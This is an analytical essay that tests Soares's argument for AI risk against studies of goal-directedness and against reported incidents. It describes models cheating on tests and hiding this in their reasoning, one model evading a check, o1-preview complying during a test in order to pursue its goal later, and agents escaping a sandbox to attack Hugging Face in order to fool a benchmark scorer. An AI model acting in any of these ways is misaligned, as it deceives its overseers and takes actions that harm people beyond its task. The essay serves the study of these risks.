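The third step requires a wide variety of obstacles, so even an ingenious recovery from one is not enough. Agents that recover well from one kind of injected fault but badly from another would only partly want their outcomes, which fits Soares's view that wanting is a matter of degree.

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how goal-directed a model is by comparing its performance on a task with how well it could do if it fully used its abilities. They estimate that potential performance by testing the abilities separately on smaller subtasks. Poor performance can mean that a model lacks an ability or that it doesn't use one it has, and they count only the second as a lack of goal-directedness.

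Suppose a model finds 90 percent of faults when it only has to find them, and repairs 90 percent when someone shows it where they are. If the two are independent, it should complete about 81 percent of tasks that involve both. If it completes only 50 percent, something other than a lack of ability is causing the shortfall. For example, it may have stopped looking too early.

Across four main tasks, Everitt and colleagues found that most models were not fully goal-directed. This suggests that current agents do not make full use of their abilities even when pursuing an assigned goal. But the models date from early 2025, before OpenAI's more persistent model, and their goals came from the prompt. A perfect score would not be reassuring either. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles rely on partial goal-directedness, because the end does not justify every means. For example,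 an agent that stops rather than break out of its sandbox scores lower on persistence but behaves better.

### Goals in plain words

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini disagree most with Soares's fourth step. Soares thinks an AI's actual target is very unlikely to be exactly what its programmers intended, and compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but the people it produced want good meals and friends, and they invented birth control. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to act as though it desired whatever its written goal describes, so that people can predict its behaviour from its apparent beliefs and desires, much as they predict one another's.

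They argue that this helps with three problems in aligning AI: rewards that fail to capture what developers want, goal misgeneralisation, and systems that nobody can interpret. Their argument, like Soares's, does not require the agent to have real mental states, and they say explicitly that it is enough for the agent to behave as though it had them. They think the rise of language agents should lower estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned advanced AI by about a factor of ten.

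Some evidence from real use supports them. Anyone who read Gemini's list of goals could see that it was looking for tea and correct it. OpenAI's model wrote that it was evading a check. In the chess test and the security exercise, the models pursued the goals people had given them and showed no sign of a hidden one.

But a plainly worded goal can still lead an agent to do harm, because it rarely lists everything the agent should leave alone. "Win the game", for example, does not mention the file that stores the board. Instructions can also conflict, as they did when OpenAI's instructions and the benchmark's gave different places to post the results, and people then need to know which instruction the agent will follow. Reading an agent's reasoning also helps less than it might. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their written reasoning and, when asked about it afterwards,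 described it as wrong less than half the time.

The impossible programming tasks give some support to the fourth step. An agent that breaks the instructions to pass the tests behaves as though passing were its target, and passing tests is the sort of thing training rewards. But the agent may instead have guessed that the user cared most about the tests. Soares's prediction would gain more support if agents still put passing first when clearly told not to.

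A separate objection is that people could give agents bad goals on purpose. A critic named Yum argued that aligned systems would be useful to malicious actors. Kirk-Giannini shared many of these concerns but replied that the original claim was about humans losing control of an AI system. A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper also asked whether attackers could subvert the language model inside the agent, and how the world would get from safe language agents to lasting safety.

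### Shutdown and resources

OpenAI's long-running model is the closest thing here to evidence for the fifth step, because it treated safety limits as problems to solve. But those limits were obstacles to the task it was doing, and resisting shutdown or a change of goal would mean protecting the goal itself. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it further and returned it to limited use. OpenAI's account mentions no resistance, though the model may never have had an opportunity to resist.

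Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, came closer to the question in experiments described in the o1-preview card. A prompt strongly urged the model to pursue a goal, such as economic growth. The model then found a file showing that its developers wanted something else and would deploy it only if it complied. In some runs, o1-preview complied during the test and reasoned that this would let it pursue its original goal later. So a model can work out why an agent with a goal should protect that goal. But the goal came from the prompt, and the card calls the setting a toy. To show that a model holds a goal across contexts, experimenters would have to end the task, give the model an unrelated one with no trace of the first, and see whether it still worked towards the old outcome.

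A critical review posted under Soares's essay lists three ways in which the fifth step could fail even if the earlier ones hold. An AI could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to outweigh the task. The way it wants things might not extend to turning against people. Or developers could decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. The Gray Swan results lend some support to the first possibility, since they show that a capable model can also be restrained. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, had the lowest rate of cheating.

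That evidence comes from a fixed set of scenarios. OpenAI's standard evaluations missed the failures of its long-running model, and the company then used those failures to build new evaluations and safeguards. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a commentary on the episode, warns that a developer who patches each new issue as it appears is "sitting on a time bomb". *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because behaving well could also help a system achieve bad goals.

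For the sixth step, there are real cases of agents gaining access they were not supposed to have. The largest was in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a security benchmark broke out of their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the benchmark's scoring program. Their behavior was harmful and resourceful, and as far as anyone has shown, its purpose was to get a benchmark score. In the 2024 security exercise, o1-preview likewise used its extra access to get the text it had been told to find.

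To support the claim about power, an agent would have to gather resources its task did not require, or keep them for use afterward. It is not obvious that agents with goals would generally do this. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* reports that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the argument in 2024 and found gaps in the step from having ends to using harmful means. Gallow sees "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thinks calling catastrophe the default outcome vastly overstates the case. An agent that breaks into another company's systems to improve its score has already done harm, whether or not it would have sought the access for any other purpose.
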